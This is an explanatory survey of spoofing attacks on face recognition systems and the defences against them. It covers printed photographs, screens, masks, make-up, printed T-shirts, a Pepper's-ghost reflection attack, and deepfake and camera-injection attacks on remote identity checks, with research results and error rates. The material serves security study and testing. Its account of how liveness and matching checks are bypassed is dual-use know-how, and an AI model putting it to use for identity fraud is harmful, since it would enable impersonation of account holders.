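# Spoofing attacks on face recognition: the techniques, the simulated attacks that expose them, and the defences

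## How does face recognition decide who someone is, and where can it be deceived?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to establish whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, banks use it to open accounts remotely, and police forces use it to search collections of photographs. A spoofing attack is an attempt to make such a system give the wrong answer. The attacker may hold up a photograph or a screen, wear a mask, feed a false video into the software behind the camera, obtain a passport with a portrait blended from two people, or wear a pattern computed in advance. Some of these attacks take skill and money, but not all do. Marcel (2025), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, recalls that in 2019 a group of primary school children in China showed that a photograph of the owner would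 open a face-recognition locker.

### From a face to a list of numbers

When a user enrols, the system stores a reference, which may be the user's photograph, as in a passport chip, or only the numbers that the software extracts from it. At each later attempt, a camera takes a new image and the software compares it with the reference. An attacker can interfere with either stage, which *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) formalises as the procedures of enrolment and authentication.

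When a traveller stands at a border gate, the camera captures a frame and a detector, usually a separate neural network, finds the face in it. The software then aligns the face by locating five landmarks (typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until they fall on standard positions, and cropping out the rest. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites an early result in which alignment raised the accuracy of one recognition network, FaceNet, from 98.87 to 99.63 per cent, eliminating about two thirds of its errors.

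A second network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be close to the embeddings of other images of the same person and far from those of anyone else. *ArcFace* (2018), by Deng, Guo and colleagues, describes a training method on which much later work builds. It uses crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers, each embedding acting as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. Every person in the training set has a central direction, and the network learns to point all of that person's embeddings towards it. Before scoring an image, ArcFace adds a fixed angle to the gap between the image's embedding and its person's central direction, so the network has to bring the two closer together than a correct answer alone would require. The typical gap shrinks from about 90 degrees to about 30 during training.

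Once training ends, the engineers discard the list of centres and keep only the part that produces embeddings. This part can then produce an embedding for any face, including faces of people who were never in the training data. However, training only teaches it to tell people apart, not to distinguish a living face from a picture of one.

### Comparison and threshold

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most systems take the cosine of the angle between them:

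$$s(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system reports a match when the score reaches the match threshold, which is 0.30 here.

Suppose each embedding has just three numbers. The traveller's passport photograph gives (2, 1, 2) and the picture taken at the gate gives (1, 2, 2), both of length 3. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 3 × 3, gives a score of 0.89, which is above the threshold of 0.30, so the gate opens. If somebody else tries the same passport and the camera image gives (2, 1, −2), also of length 3, the sum is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. The score is then 1/9, or 0.11, and the gate stays shut. The genuine pair is 27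 degrees apart and the impostor pair 84, while the threshold is about 73.

A threshold as low as 0.30 is realistic. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured one of their own models and found that pairs of different people typically score almost exactly 0, with 99 per cent scoring below 0.11. On their full test set, one such pair in 10,000 reached 0.195 and one in a million reached 0.339. These numbers do not apply to other products. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 100 and others from 300 to 10,000. It also explains that a score is never a probability, so the 0.89 above does not mean an 89 per cent chance that the two images show one person.

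Two error rates describe a matcher at a given threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Operators therefore choose an acceptable FMR and set the threshold to achieve it, which also determines the FNMR. In NIST's public tests of more than 350 algorithms, a product that came 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08 per cent of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

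Such figures hold only for the conditions under which they were measured. Dai and colleagues found that 88.6 per cent of the people in their test set also seemed to appear in the model's training data. When they removed those people and eliminated duplicates, the one-in-a-million threshold rose from 0.339 to 0.527, and the FNMR at that threshold rose from 1.38 to 19.14 per cent. For people outside the training data, a threshold of 0.30 is therefore a good deal laxer than it looks. The threshold also depends on alignment. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) checked four thresholds that researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021, believing that they let through 1 per cent of impostors. The thresholds let through roughly that share on aligned crops, but between 2.3 and 5.4 per cent on whole, unaligned photographs.

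### One face or a whole gallery

The border gate performs one-to-one verification, checking whether the traveller is the person they claim to be. One-to-many identification starts without a claimed identity, compares a face with everyone in a gallery, and returns anyone who scores above the threshold. Watchlist cameras work this way, as do checks for people applying for a second passport under a new name.

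Identification is harder than verification because every additional person in the gallery is another chance of a false match. Suppose a matcher has a false match rate of one in a million and the gallery holds 350,000 people, about the size of the one NIST uses to study demographic differences. If the comparisons were independent, a search for someone not in the gallery would return a wrong name about 30 per cent of the time. At a false match rate of one in a hundred million, that would happen about 0.35 per cent of the time, and Dai and colleagues say searches of large galleries may need that rate or a stricter one. For searches, NIST uses false positive and false negative identification rates instead of false match and false non-match rates. It also reports them by group, since the same threshold produces different error rates for different groups. One algorithm in its guide produced about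 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for European women, partly because the gallery held over three times as many East Asian women.

### Where the attacks enter

The false match rate (FMR) applies to an impostor who presents their own face and makes no effort to look like someone else. *Casting the Net!* states that if the test data represent the population, such an impostor's chance of success equals the FMR. An FMR of one in a million is excellent protection against that impostor, but it is very little guide to how well the system resists someone who presents a picture of the right face.

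*Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023) sorts the known attacks into five groups by the part of the system they target, and the international standard on the subject lists nine points of attack. Nearly all deceptions that involve a face use one of four entry points.

An attacker can deceive the system by showing the camera something other than a face in its ordinary state. This is called a presentation attack, and the object or image used, such as a print, screen or mask, is the attack instrument. A real person using the system as intended makes a bona fide presentation. Marcel points out that a presentation attack happens entirely outside the system, so the attacker does not need to know how the software works.

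An injection attack bypasses the camera, which may be pointing at an empty room. *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a 2024 European technical specification, defines the attack as replacing the sample from the capture device with another before the software extracts features. Remote identity checks are the natural target because the camera and the device belong to the user.

An attacker can corrupt the **enrolled photograph**, which the system uses as its reference. A morph is one face image blended from two people so that both match it. If it gets into a passport, either person can present a living, undisguised face at the gate and score above the threshold. ISO/IEC 20059, an international standard for measuring resistance to morphing, treats this as an attack on enrolment (ISO/IEC, 2025).

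**An attacker can exploit the network's own errors.** An embedding network's results match human judgement on ordinary faces, but may not on unusual ones. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports reconstructed faces that look unlike their targets but still score above strict thresholds, in some cases higher than two real photographs of the same person. An adversarial pattern is a change to an image or to a face's appearance, computed to make the network give a wrong answer. An attacker can present the pattern to the camera, for example on a pair of printed glasses, or put it in an image file that enters the system after the camera.

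Because the matcher measures only how alike two faces are, systems exposed to fraud need a separate component to decide whether the camera sees a live person or an attack instrument. This is called presentation attack detection (PAD), or liveness detection. CITeR (2025), a US research centre for identification technology, shows matching and liveness detection as separate checks that both feed the decision. A more accurate matcher still needs PAD, and may need it more, because a good picture of a person resembles that person and an accurate matcher detects the resemblance. Marcel cites experiments from 2017 in which three neural-network matchers without PAD accepted between 97.0 and 99.9 per cent of presentation attacks.

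### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker has one of two aims, impersonation or concealment. Impersonation means being taken for a particular other person. Maple and colleagues distinguish it from a looser version, in which the attacker can be taken for any enrolled person. Concealment, also called obfuscation, evasion or dodging, means not being recognised as oneself. It matters mostly in one-to-many searches. NIST gives the example of someone who was refused a visa and applies again under another name, and who benefits if the search misses the old record.

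An impersonator needs a score above the threshold and a concealer needs one below it, so raising the threshold to keep impersonators out makes it easier for people in disguise to avoid recognition. Successful impersonation does not imply successful concealment, or the reverse. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite work showing that an altered image that matches its target may still match the person it shows.

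The attacker's knowledge of the target model matters mainly for computed patterns. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the image will affect the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that attackers usually get around this by computing the pattern on a different model and hoping it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer when it succeeds. Developers need white-box results because they show how badly a model can fail, but an attack on someone else's commercial product is nearly always black-box.

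### Counting the failures

PAD makes two kinds of mistake, each measured by its own rate. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that PAD classifies as real people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people it misclassifies as attacks. A detector that rejected everyone would have an APCER of 0 and a BPCER of 100 per cent, so neither rate means much without the other.

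An attack that gets past PAD still has to match. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks that get past both PAD and the matcher. Suppose testers present 200 masks, each made to look like an enrolled person. PAD stops 190 and lets 10 through, so the APCER is 10/200, or 5 per cent. The matcher rejects 2 of those 10 because the likeness is poor and accepts 8, so the IAPAR is 8/200, or 4 per cent. Dividing 8 by 10 instead would give the matcher's failure rate on only the masks that had passed PAD.

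Real users also have to pass both checks. If PAD wrongly rejects 3 per cent of them and the matcher wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the rest, about 4 per cent fail on the first try. A stricter detector rejects more real users, which is why operators do not simply make it strict enough to stop every mask.

The words "of one kind" in the definition of APCER are there for a reason. Say that a detector misses 1 per cent of printed photographs, 2 per cent of screens and 40 per cent of masks. The plain average is 14 per cent, a number that describes none of the three and hides the only one an attacker would care about. Pooling the raw counts can be worse still, because the result then depends on how many of each instrument the testers happened to bring:

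| Instrument | Attacks presented | Attacks that pass PAD | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Screen | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Mask | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All pooled | 1,050 | 35 | 3.3% |

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard for testing defences against spoofing, compares two imaginary systems facing ten attack instruments. The first detects 90 per cent of attacks overall but misses every attack with the tenth instrument. The second detects 85 per cent of attacks with each instrument. The second is the better product despite its lower average, because anyone who finds out about the tenth instrument can get past the first system every time. The standard notes an exception for settings where something else keeps that instrument away. For example, a guard beside the gate might stop people wearing masks.

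PAD rates are also much less precise than matching rates. A laboratory can compute an FMR from millions of stored image pairs. By a common rule of thumb, supporting a claim of one in a million takes at least ten false matches, and therefore about ten million independent comparisons. PAD tests are much smaller because a person usually has to hold up each mask. If 10 of 200 attempts succeed, chance alone means the true APCER could be anywhere between roughly 3 and 9 per cent. The tester's skill adds more uncertainty than chance does. ISO/IEC say that a different tester may get a higher or lower rate with the same kind of instrument, and that laboratories cannot necessarily reproduce one another's figures.

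### Three meanings of "simulated attack"

Researchers use the phrase for three quite different exercises.

In a digital simulation, a program optimises a pattern against a face recognition model, without anyone standing in front of a camera. It starts from a face image, measures the model's score, changes the pixels slightly to move the score towards the attacker's goal, and repeats. The method is inexpensive and exact, but how well its results apply to a working system depends on how faithfully the software copies the real steps from lens to decision. Parlayıcı and colleagues took images altered so as not to match the people in them and passed them through detection, alignment and cropping, where earlier evaluation practice would have scored them as whole photographs. One standard attack's success rate fell by 30.5 percentage points from 54.8 per cent, and another's fell by 6.9 points from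 92.9 per cent, so an experiment that skipped alignment would have overstated both.

The second exercise searches for failures among rendered faces. A simulator draws face images from adjustable parameters such as shape, skin texture, pose and light. A search program varies those parameters to find combinations that cause the matcher to make errors, such as matching two different faces. The search doesn't have to involve an attacker. It produces a set of conditions under which the matcher is weak, and because the simulator controls every parameter, the researcher knows which change caused the error. Rendered images alone can't show whether real faces under real lamps cause the same error.

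In the third, testers attack a finished product the way a fraudster would, with physical instruments or injected video, and count how often they get in. The test covers the camera, the PAD, the matcher and whatever else the vendor has built, including parts that no outsider can inspect. It is slow and covers only the instruments the testers thought to bring. Laboratories have staged presentation attacks this way for years, but injection testing is newer. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering it against the European specification in June 2026 (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026), and an international standard is due in 2027.

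## How do photographs, screens and masks fool the system?

A matcher checks only likeness, so PAD has to stop photographs, screens and masks. Most of the experiments below tested matchers without PAD, so their acceptance rates measure how good a likeness each instrument is and how many attacks PAD would have to catch.

### Why a matcher accepts a photograph

An ordinary camera records a face as a flat grid of colours. A printed photograph is already flat, so when it faces the lens squarely, the camera records the same eyes, nose and mouth in the same proportions. The print may have less contrast, a slight colour cast and some blur, but two genuine pictures of one person also differ in these ways when they are taken by different cameras in different rooms.

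Training makes the network ignore such differences, because it has to place the embeddings of one person's images close together even when the images were taken with different cameras, in different lighting and years apart. If the training set included a photo of that person's framed portrait, training would pull its embedding towards the others too, however the paper and glass had changed the image.

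An older kind of matcher, based on inter-session variability modelling (ISV), puts the same idea into a formula, which Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017), in *Deeply Vulnerable*, set out as follows:

$$\mu_{i,j}=m+u_{i,j}+d_i$$

Here μ is the list of numbers describing image *j* of person *i*, *m* describes the average face, *d* what distinguishes the person, and *u* what distinguishes the session, such as the light and the pose. The matcher estimates *u* and removes it before comparing faces. If paper or a screen alters an image much as a change in lighting would, the matcher counts the alteration as part of *u* and removes it. Neural networks contain no such formula, but their training pushes them towards the same result. *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks* (Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, 2018) attributes the vulnerability of neural matchers to this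 ability to discount variation between sessions.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the idea on five matchers. They set each threshold using only real users and ordinary impostors, then presented printed photographs and replayed images from three research collections. The table gives the results for the three collections combined, at a threshold chosen for an FMR of 0.1 per cent.

| Matcher | Type | Real users rejected | Attacks accepted |
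|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | Neural network | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| LightCNN | Neural network | 1.7% | 99.6% |
| VGG-Face | Neural network | 3.8% | 92.7% |
| ROC-SDK | Commercial product | 6.7% | 84.5% |
| ISV | Older statistical method | 45.0% | 36.1% |

The fewer real users a matcher rejected, the more attacks it accepted. Only ISV stopped most of the attacks, but it also rejected nearly half of the real users. The commercial product did not process some of the images, possibly because of their quality, which may explain its somewhat lower acceptance rate. The experimenters could not check this because the product's internals are secret.

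A stricter threshold does little to stop a good photograph, because the photograph scores about the same as the person it shows. A threshold high enough to reject the photograph will also reject the person.

### Prints and screens

A print reproduces the layout, shading and approximate colours of a face, which are the features a matcher compares. It has no depth, does not move and does not reflect light as skin does. The five matchers accepted 81 to 100 per cent of prints, depending on the matcher and the collection, when the threshold was set so that false matches and false non-matches were about equally common.

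Early liveness checks often looked for blinking, and attackers responded with the cut-out, a printed photograph with holes for their own eyes. *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems* (Ramachandra and Busch, 2017) lists a research collection that includes cut photographs and curved ones. Cutting or bending a photograph is meant to fool presentation attack detection (PAD), while the matcher still receives much the same picture.

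Unlike a photograph, a replayed video shows the face blinking, turning and changing expression. The image is still flat, however, and the recording cannot respond to an instruction that its maker did not foresee. The five matchers accepted 78 to 99 per cent of low-quality replays and 82 to 100 per cent of high-quality ones. Mohammadi and colleagues found that high-quality replays generally did best in the newest collection, which used the most recent screens. In that collection, VGG-Face accepted 91 per cent of prints and 99.7 per cent of replays.

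*Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021) tested face and voice recognition with recordings of people speaking, replayed on a screen and through a loudspeaker. A FaceNet matcher accepted 96.87 per cent of the replayed faces, while a speaker recognition system accepted 25.93 per cent of the replayed voices.

### Photographs held up to phones and laptops

Researchers had fooled the face login on Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba laptops by 2009. *Evaluating the Resilience of Face Recognition Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Omar and Ivrissimtzis, 2015) tested four login programs for Windows and Android with phone snapshots of users, pictures of their identity cards and photographs from social media. All four were vulnerable, even to very crude attempts. Later in the decade, SecurityBrief UK reported that the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond had held a good paper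 portrait in front of 110 smartphones and fooled 42 of them.

Photographs still unlock many phones. The British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 models since October 2022, and a printed photograph fooled 133 of them, or 64 per cent. Speight, reporting the results for Which? in 2026, gives failure rates of 53 per cent in 2023, 72 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025. The Dutch figures are similar. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that of 133 phones tested since June 2023 and still on sale, 92 failed, or 69 per cent, up from 43 per cent three years earlier. Neither series tests the same phones each year, so part of the change may come from which models were released and tested.

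The phones that resist photographs do so in different ways. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to measure its depth, and Biometric Update says this is why flat prints generally fail to fool iPhones. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use an ordinary flat image and rely on machine learning to reject photographs, so the lack of a depth sensor does not by itself explain why cheap phones fail. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series also passed, although Which? had fooled the S25 range. Motorola told Which? that it offers face unlock mainly for convenience and recommends a PIN, password or pattern as more secure. Most British banking apps do not accept the weaker systems, but a thief who gets past the lock screen may still reach the owner's messages, photographs and email.

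### Masks

A mask adds the depth that prints and screens lack. The simplest mask is a paper photograph bent or folded to follow the shape of a face. This gives it rough depth, but the skin is still printed and the expression is fixed. The matcher is still comparing a printed portrait, so the success rates for flat prints are the closest guide to how often the mask will fool it, though folds and distortion may make the mask less successful.

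Rigid masks copy the shape of the face more closely, including the nose, brow and cheeks, but their surface doesn't move as skin does when the wearer speaks. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which most matchers accepted more than 78 per cent of such masks. The lowest acceptance rate it cites, 65.7 per cent, was for an ISV matcher.

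Public demonstrations have also used rigid models. In 2017 the Vietnamese security company Bkav presented a mask that it used against the iPhone X. The following year a Forbes reporter commissioned a 3D-printed copy of his own head and tried it on a range of phones (Whittaker, 2018, *3D-printed heads let hackers*). Both demonstrations show that a three-dimensional copy is a serious threat to phones, but a handful of attempts is too few to establish an error rate.

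Silicone masks are flexible, so they can follow some of the wearer's movements, and a skilled maker can give them convincing skin. They can also deceive people. Ramachandra and Busch mention a young passenger from Hong Kong who got past border officials and boarded a flight to Canada in a silicone mask of an old man. That mask was used to conceal the passenger's identity. Impersonating someone is harder, because the mask has to resemble that particular person closely enough to match.

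Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often professionally made masks fool face recognition. A special-effects company made masks of six volunteers, who cooperated fully, for about $4,000 each. The experimenters recorded 160 videos of the masks, some on a wearer and some on a stand, and submitted them to three matchers. FaceNet accepted 22.6 per cent, LightCNN 42.1 per cent and VGG-Face 57.9 per cent. The same matchers had accepted almost all attacks that used flat images.

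Surprisingly, a mask costing thousands of dollars worked much less well than a sheet of paper. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the masks were less realistic than the flat pictures. A photograph preserves a person's exact proportions, whereas a mask maker has to recreate them. This would also explain why FaceNet accepted the most flat attacks but the fewest masks, since a more accurate matcher is better at rejecting an imperfect likeness. Lighting may also have mattered. LightCNN accepted 48.7 per cent of masks under ceiling lights and 27.5 per cent when a lamp lit them from the left, although with about 40 videos in each condition the difference could be partly chance.

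*Custom silicone Face Masks* (Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with eight masks, three smartphone cameras and two commercial matchers. At a threshold for an FMR of 0.1 per cent, the matchers accepted between 3.3 and 28.2 per cent of the masks, depending on product and camera. At 0.01 per cent they accepted no masks and still rejected no real users. A stricter threshold can therefore stop a mask that is a mediocre likeness, but it cannot stop a good photograph. The evidence comes from only eight masks, all photographed on stands with artificial eyes, and a better mask could score higher. Cheaper masks are also on the market, including printed nylon ones that *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) tests on people and mannequins.

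### Make-up

Make-up attacks complicate PAD because the camera sees a live face, with real depth and warmth, that can blink and follow instructions. The attacker paints on shadows, lines and colours that suggest someone else's features, but the make-up doesn't change the bones underneath or the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth.

Make-up attacks usually fail because the likeness is not close enough. In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), genuine pairs had an average similarity score of 0.945 and ordinary impostors 0.057. Make-up raised the impostors' average only to 0.168, though the best attempt reached 0.837. The matcher accepted 17.1 per cent of attacks at a false match rate of 1 per cent, 6.3 per cent at 0.1 per cent and 2.1 per cent at 0.01 per cent. At 0.001 per cent it accepted none, but it also began to reject genuine pairs,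 at a rate of 6.3 per cent.

Strict thresholds stop most make-up attacks, but at a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, an attacker wearing make-up was still about 200 times as likely to get through as an impostor who made no effort to resemble the target. Much depends on the skill of whoever applies the make-up and, presumably, on how alike the two faces already were.

### A face on a T-shirt

A face printed on clothing reproduces what any printed photograph does, and the cloth can curve somewhat with the body beneath. But the wearer's real face is above it, so the attack works only if the software finds the printed face and uses it instead.

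Ibsen and colleagues examined both steps in an April 2026 study, using 100 different shirts printed with computer-generated faces. At least two of the eight participants wore each shirt, and every wearer went through eight recording scenarios, which gave 1,608 attack images. For comparison, 19 people without the shirts provided 152 bona fide presentations.

Three widely used face detectors found the printed face in more than 99 per cent of cases. All three also found the wearer's real face in every image when the wearer simply stood there, and they found it 97 per cent of the time behind a face mask. The average dropped to 7.6 per cent only when wearers covered their faces with their hands. That might work at an unattended camera, but a guard would probably notice it.

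If the system selects the printed face, the matcher almost always accepts it. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) tested two face recognition systems on these attacks in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, and the 2026 study gives the acceptance rate as about 99 per cent. That figure assumes the attacker knows the reference image, for instance from the identity document used at the gate. It also excludes attempts that fail because the software picks the wearer's own face, so it does not measure the chance of getting through a border gate in such a shirt.

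Ibsen and colleagues detected the attack from the position of the face. They compared the top of the lowest face in the image with the top of the person's body, and this separated every attack from every bona fide presentation in their collection. The best of five earlier detectors had an error rate of about 12.5 per cent at the setting where it misclassified attacks and real people equally often. Most PAD software examines only a tight crop around the face, which excludes the rest of the body. The new method assumes that only one person is in view, and it would have to be combined with ordinary PAD to handle someone raising the printed face in front of their own.

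### The Ghost Attack

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted a nineteenth-century stage illusion known as Pepper's ghost. A sheet of glass stands between the camera and a face. The camera sees the face through the glass, together with the reflection of a second face on a bright screen. The two overlap in the recorded image:

$$I_{\text{captured}}=(1-R)\,I_{\text{face}}+R\,I_{\text{ghost}}$$

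*R* is the share of light that the glass reflects, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimate at about 9 per cent. If both faces are equally bright, the captured image is 91 per cent original face and 9 per cent ghost. The ghost has to be about ten times as bright to contribute equally (0.91 / 0.09 ≈ 10). The experiments covered brightness ratios from 1 to 10, so the blend was nearly even at the highest ratio.

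The paper's central claim is that the attack defeats the matcher, presentation attack detection (PAD) and morph detection at the same time. Its results come from 8,482 frames, taken from videos of 100 people, in which the ghost ranged from absent to full strength. The table shows how five matchers responded at a threshold meant to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1 per cent.

| Matcher | Frames accepted as the projected person | Frames accepted as an uninvolved third person | Videos with at least one accepted frame, out of 100 |
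|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.00% | 0.04% | 2 |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0.00% | 22 |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0.00% | 27 |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 19 |
| ArcFace | 0.00% | 13.46% | 81 |

The paper's headline figure is higher, with ArcFace accepting 32.75 per cent of frames at an FMR of 5 per cent. But only 6.73 per cent of frames matched the projected person, while 25.34 per cent matched somebody who appeared in neither picture. Such a match might suit an attacker who is happy to be taken for anyone enrolled, but it is not targeted impersonation. At a threshold this loose, comparing a face with nearly a hundred other people will produce some false matches even without a ghost.

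The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l are better evidence. AdaFace accepted at least one frame in 22 of the 100 videos and buffalo_l in 27, and every accepted frame matched the projected person. A system that keeps trying frames until one matches would have accepted those attacks. MagFace resisted almost completely, but it also rejected 14.81 per cent of genuine comparisons, whereas AdaFace and buffalo_l rejected none.

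The PAD result is much weaker, because no live person took part. The experimenters used photographs on a laptop screen as the "real" faces, to make the tests reproducible and to avoid research on human subjects. They argue that live faces would not have changed their conclusions, partly because the PAD models rarely flagged the laptop photographs as attacks. But a working detector should have flagged them, because presenting a photograph on a screen is itself an attack.

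Without the ghost, the three PAD models passed 94.25, 89.75 and 95.00 per cent of these screen photographs as live. With the ghost at full strength, they passed 94.50, 79.50 and 89.25 per cent. The ghost made almost no difference to the first model and led the other two to reject more of the photographs. Fitzsimmons and Czajka had trained two of the models themselves on collections that include screen replays, so those two were failing at a task they had been trained for. The experiment shows that these three models are poor at catching screens. Whether a ghost over a living face would get past a competent detector remains unknown.

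This objection applies less to the matcher result, because matchers score a face and a good picture of it almost alike. A laptop photograph is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person when only the matcher is being tested. Some doubt remains, because a living head moves and the two faces would not stay aligned. The thresholds were also lax. An FMR of 1 per cent is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate used in NIST's border tests, and the paper reports no results at a rate that strict.

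For comparison, the experimenters also tested the four morph detectors on 100 ordinary digital morphs. At a threshold set to flag 3 per cent of genuine images, two detectors caught every digital morph but missed 20.4 and 50.5 per cent of the ghost frames. The other two missed 40 and 100 per cent of the digital morphs, so their failures on ghosts are not very informative. Some of the misses may be frames in which the ghost was faint or absent. The blend was also a poor morph, matching both contributors at once in fewer than 0.4 per cent of frames even at an FMR of 5 per cent.

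The word "simultaneously" should also be read cautiously, because the paper gives a separate failure rate for each component but no rate for frames that passed all three. It also did not test a camera that measures depth, such as the one in Face ID. Such a camera would have measured a flat laptop screen in this experiment, but in a real attack it would face the attacker's head through glass, and nobody has yet shown how it would respond.

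## What happens when the false image never passes through the camera?

When someone holds a photograph up to a phone, the phone photographs it again, which leaves traces that a detector can look for. An injection attack leaves none of these traces because the false data enter after the camera. The attack exploits the assumption, on which remote identity checks rely, that whatever the device reports as camera video came from its camera.

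At a border gate, it is fairly safe to assume that the image comes from the camera, since the operator owns the camera, the cable and the computer. A bank that checks a customer remotely owns none of them, and a dishonest customer can change the software on the phone or laptop. The 2025 working draft of an international standard, which shares the title *Biometric data injection attack detection* with the European specification, states that an application cannot be sure its data come from the trusted camera.

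### How the data get in, and what they show

The draft distinguishes the injection method, which is how the false data enter, from the instrument, which is the false data themselves. Some methods supply a false camera, which is software or hardware that the device treats as a real one. Others leave the real camera running and replace its pictures before they reach the software that analyses them.

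The simplest instrument is a stolen video of the victim, perhaps from an earlier identity check. It shows a living person, but only doing what they did when it was recorded. A face swap puts the victim's face onto a video of somebody else, usually the attacker. In an animated photograph, software makes a still picture of the victim follow the attacker's movements. Both are deepfakes, meaning images or videos in which software has replaced or animated a face. A fully synthetic face belongs to no real person, so it is no use for getting into an existing customer's account, but a fraudster could pair it with a forged document and open an account for a person who doesn't exist.

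A deepfake played on a screen in front of the lens is a presentation attack, but the same file fed in behind the lens is an injection attack. A defence against the injection method can therefore stop even a perfect fake. Defences against the attack instrument, which is the fake itself, can work in both cases. The draft recommends both kinds of defence.

### Why presentation attack detection finds nothing

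Much presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for signs of the attack instrument's material. Paper has a texture and a flat shine. A screen has glare, a visible edge and a pixel grid, which can interfere with the camera's own grid to produce wavy bands. An injected file was never printed or shown on a screen, so it has none of these signs. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, says that injection can also bypass any document check that relies on the physical material, traces of re-photographing or the camera's sensor.

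A stolen video is the hardest case for PAD. A real camera filmed a real face, so the skin, shadows and blinking are all genuine, and a detector that examines only the picture cannot detect the attack. The video is false because it was filmed at another time, for another purpose.

### How a face swap can turn its head

Many services ask the user to blink, smile or turn their head, on the assumption that a recording can't respond to instructions. A real-time face swap can follow them because a living person controls it. For each frame, the software finds the attacker's face, generates the victim's face with the same pose and expression, and blends it into the picture. When the service asks the user to turn left, the attacker turns left and the victim's face turns too, a fraction of a second later.

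*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains why this attack defeats a typical remote check. An attacker who has the victim's identity document can generate a face that passes the face matcher, and the attacker's own movements pass the liveness test. Both checks work as designed, but neither tests whether the matching face belongs to the person who is moving.

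### "Seeing is Living?"

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the first systematic test of deepfakes against commercial liveness services. The researchers tested six leading vendors in China, using only one photograph of each victim and no inside knowledge of the software. An attempt succeeded only if it passed the liveness check, the face matcher and, where the vendor had one, the deepfake detector.

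Five of the vendors offered a check that used a short video without asking the user to do anything. The experimenters tried six ways of generating the fakes. Some methods failed completely on some services, but every service accepted more than 40 per cent of the fakes from at least one method, and one service accepted more than 90 per cent.

Asking the user to speak or move added little protection. Four vendors had the user read out random digits, but three did not test whether the lips matched the words. One of the three advertised such a test, yet accepted a video in which the lips did not move. The fourth vendor stopped every fake whose lips did not match the sound, but remained vulnerable to fakes whose lips did. Checks that asked for random head movements were no better. The best attack method succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on one of the two services tested. None of the vendors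 checked that successive frames were continuous, so separate clips joined end to end could pass as one performance.

Two vendors had deepfake detectors, but these did not help much either. One passed 37 per cent of genuine videos and about 60 per cent of the fakes made by one method. The genuine videos came from a research collection, so the detector may pass more of the vendor's real customers, but if it passes those fakes more often than genuine videos, it is plainly measuring the wrong thing.

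Li and colleagues also tried ordinary presentation attacks on the services, and these hardly ever worked. The vendors had built a reasonable defence against prints and replays, but deepfakes bypassed it. A second round of tests included a German vendor's product that had passed tests under the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attacks. Deepfakes still succeeded 84 per cent of the time against its basic check and 82 per cent against the version with head movements. They succeeded 90 per cent of the time against a French service and 52 per cent against a Korean one.

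Most of these tests sent files straight to the vendor's service, so they measured how well the service analysed a video but not any protection in a phone app. To test the apps as well, the experimenters replaced the camera stream in four widely used Chinese apps, including an airline's and an insurer's, and attacked the accounts of consenting volunteers. All four apps were vulnerable. These results are now out of date, because both the generators and the services have changed. One vendor responded by joining a deepfake detection project.

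### Services and fraud cases since 2025

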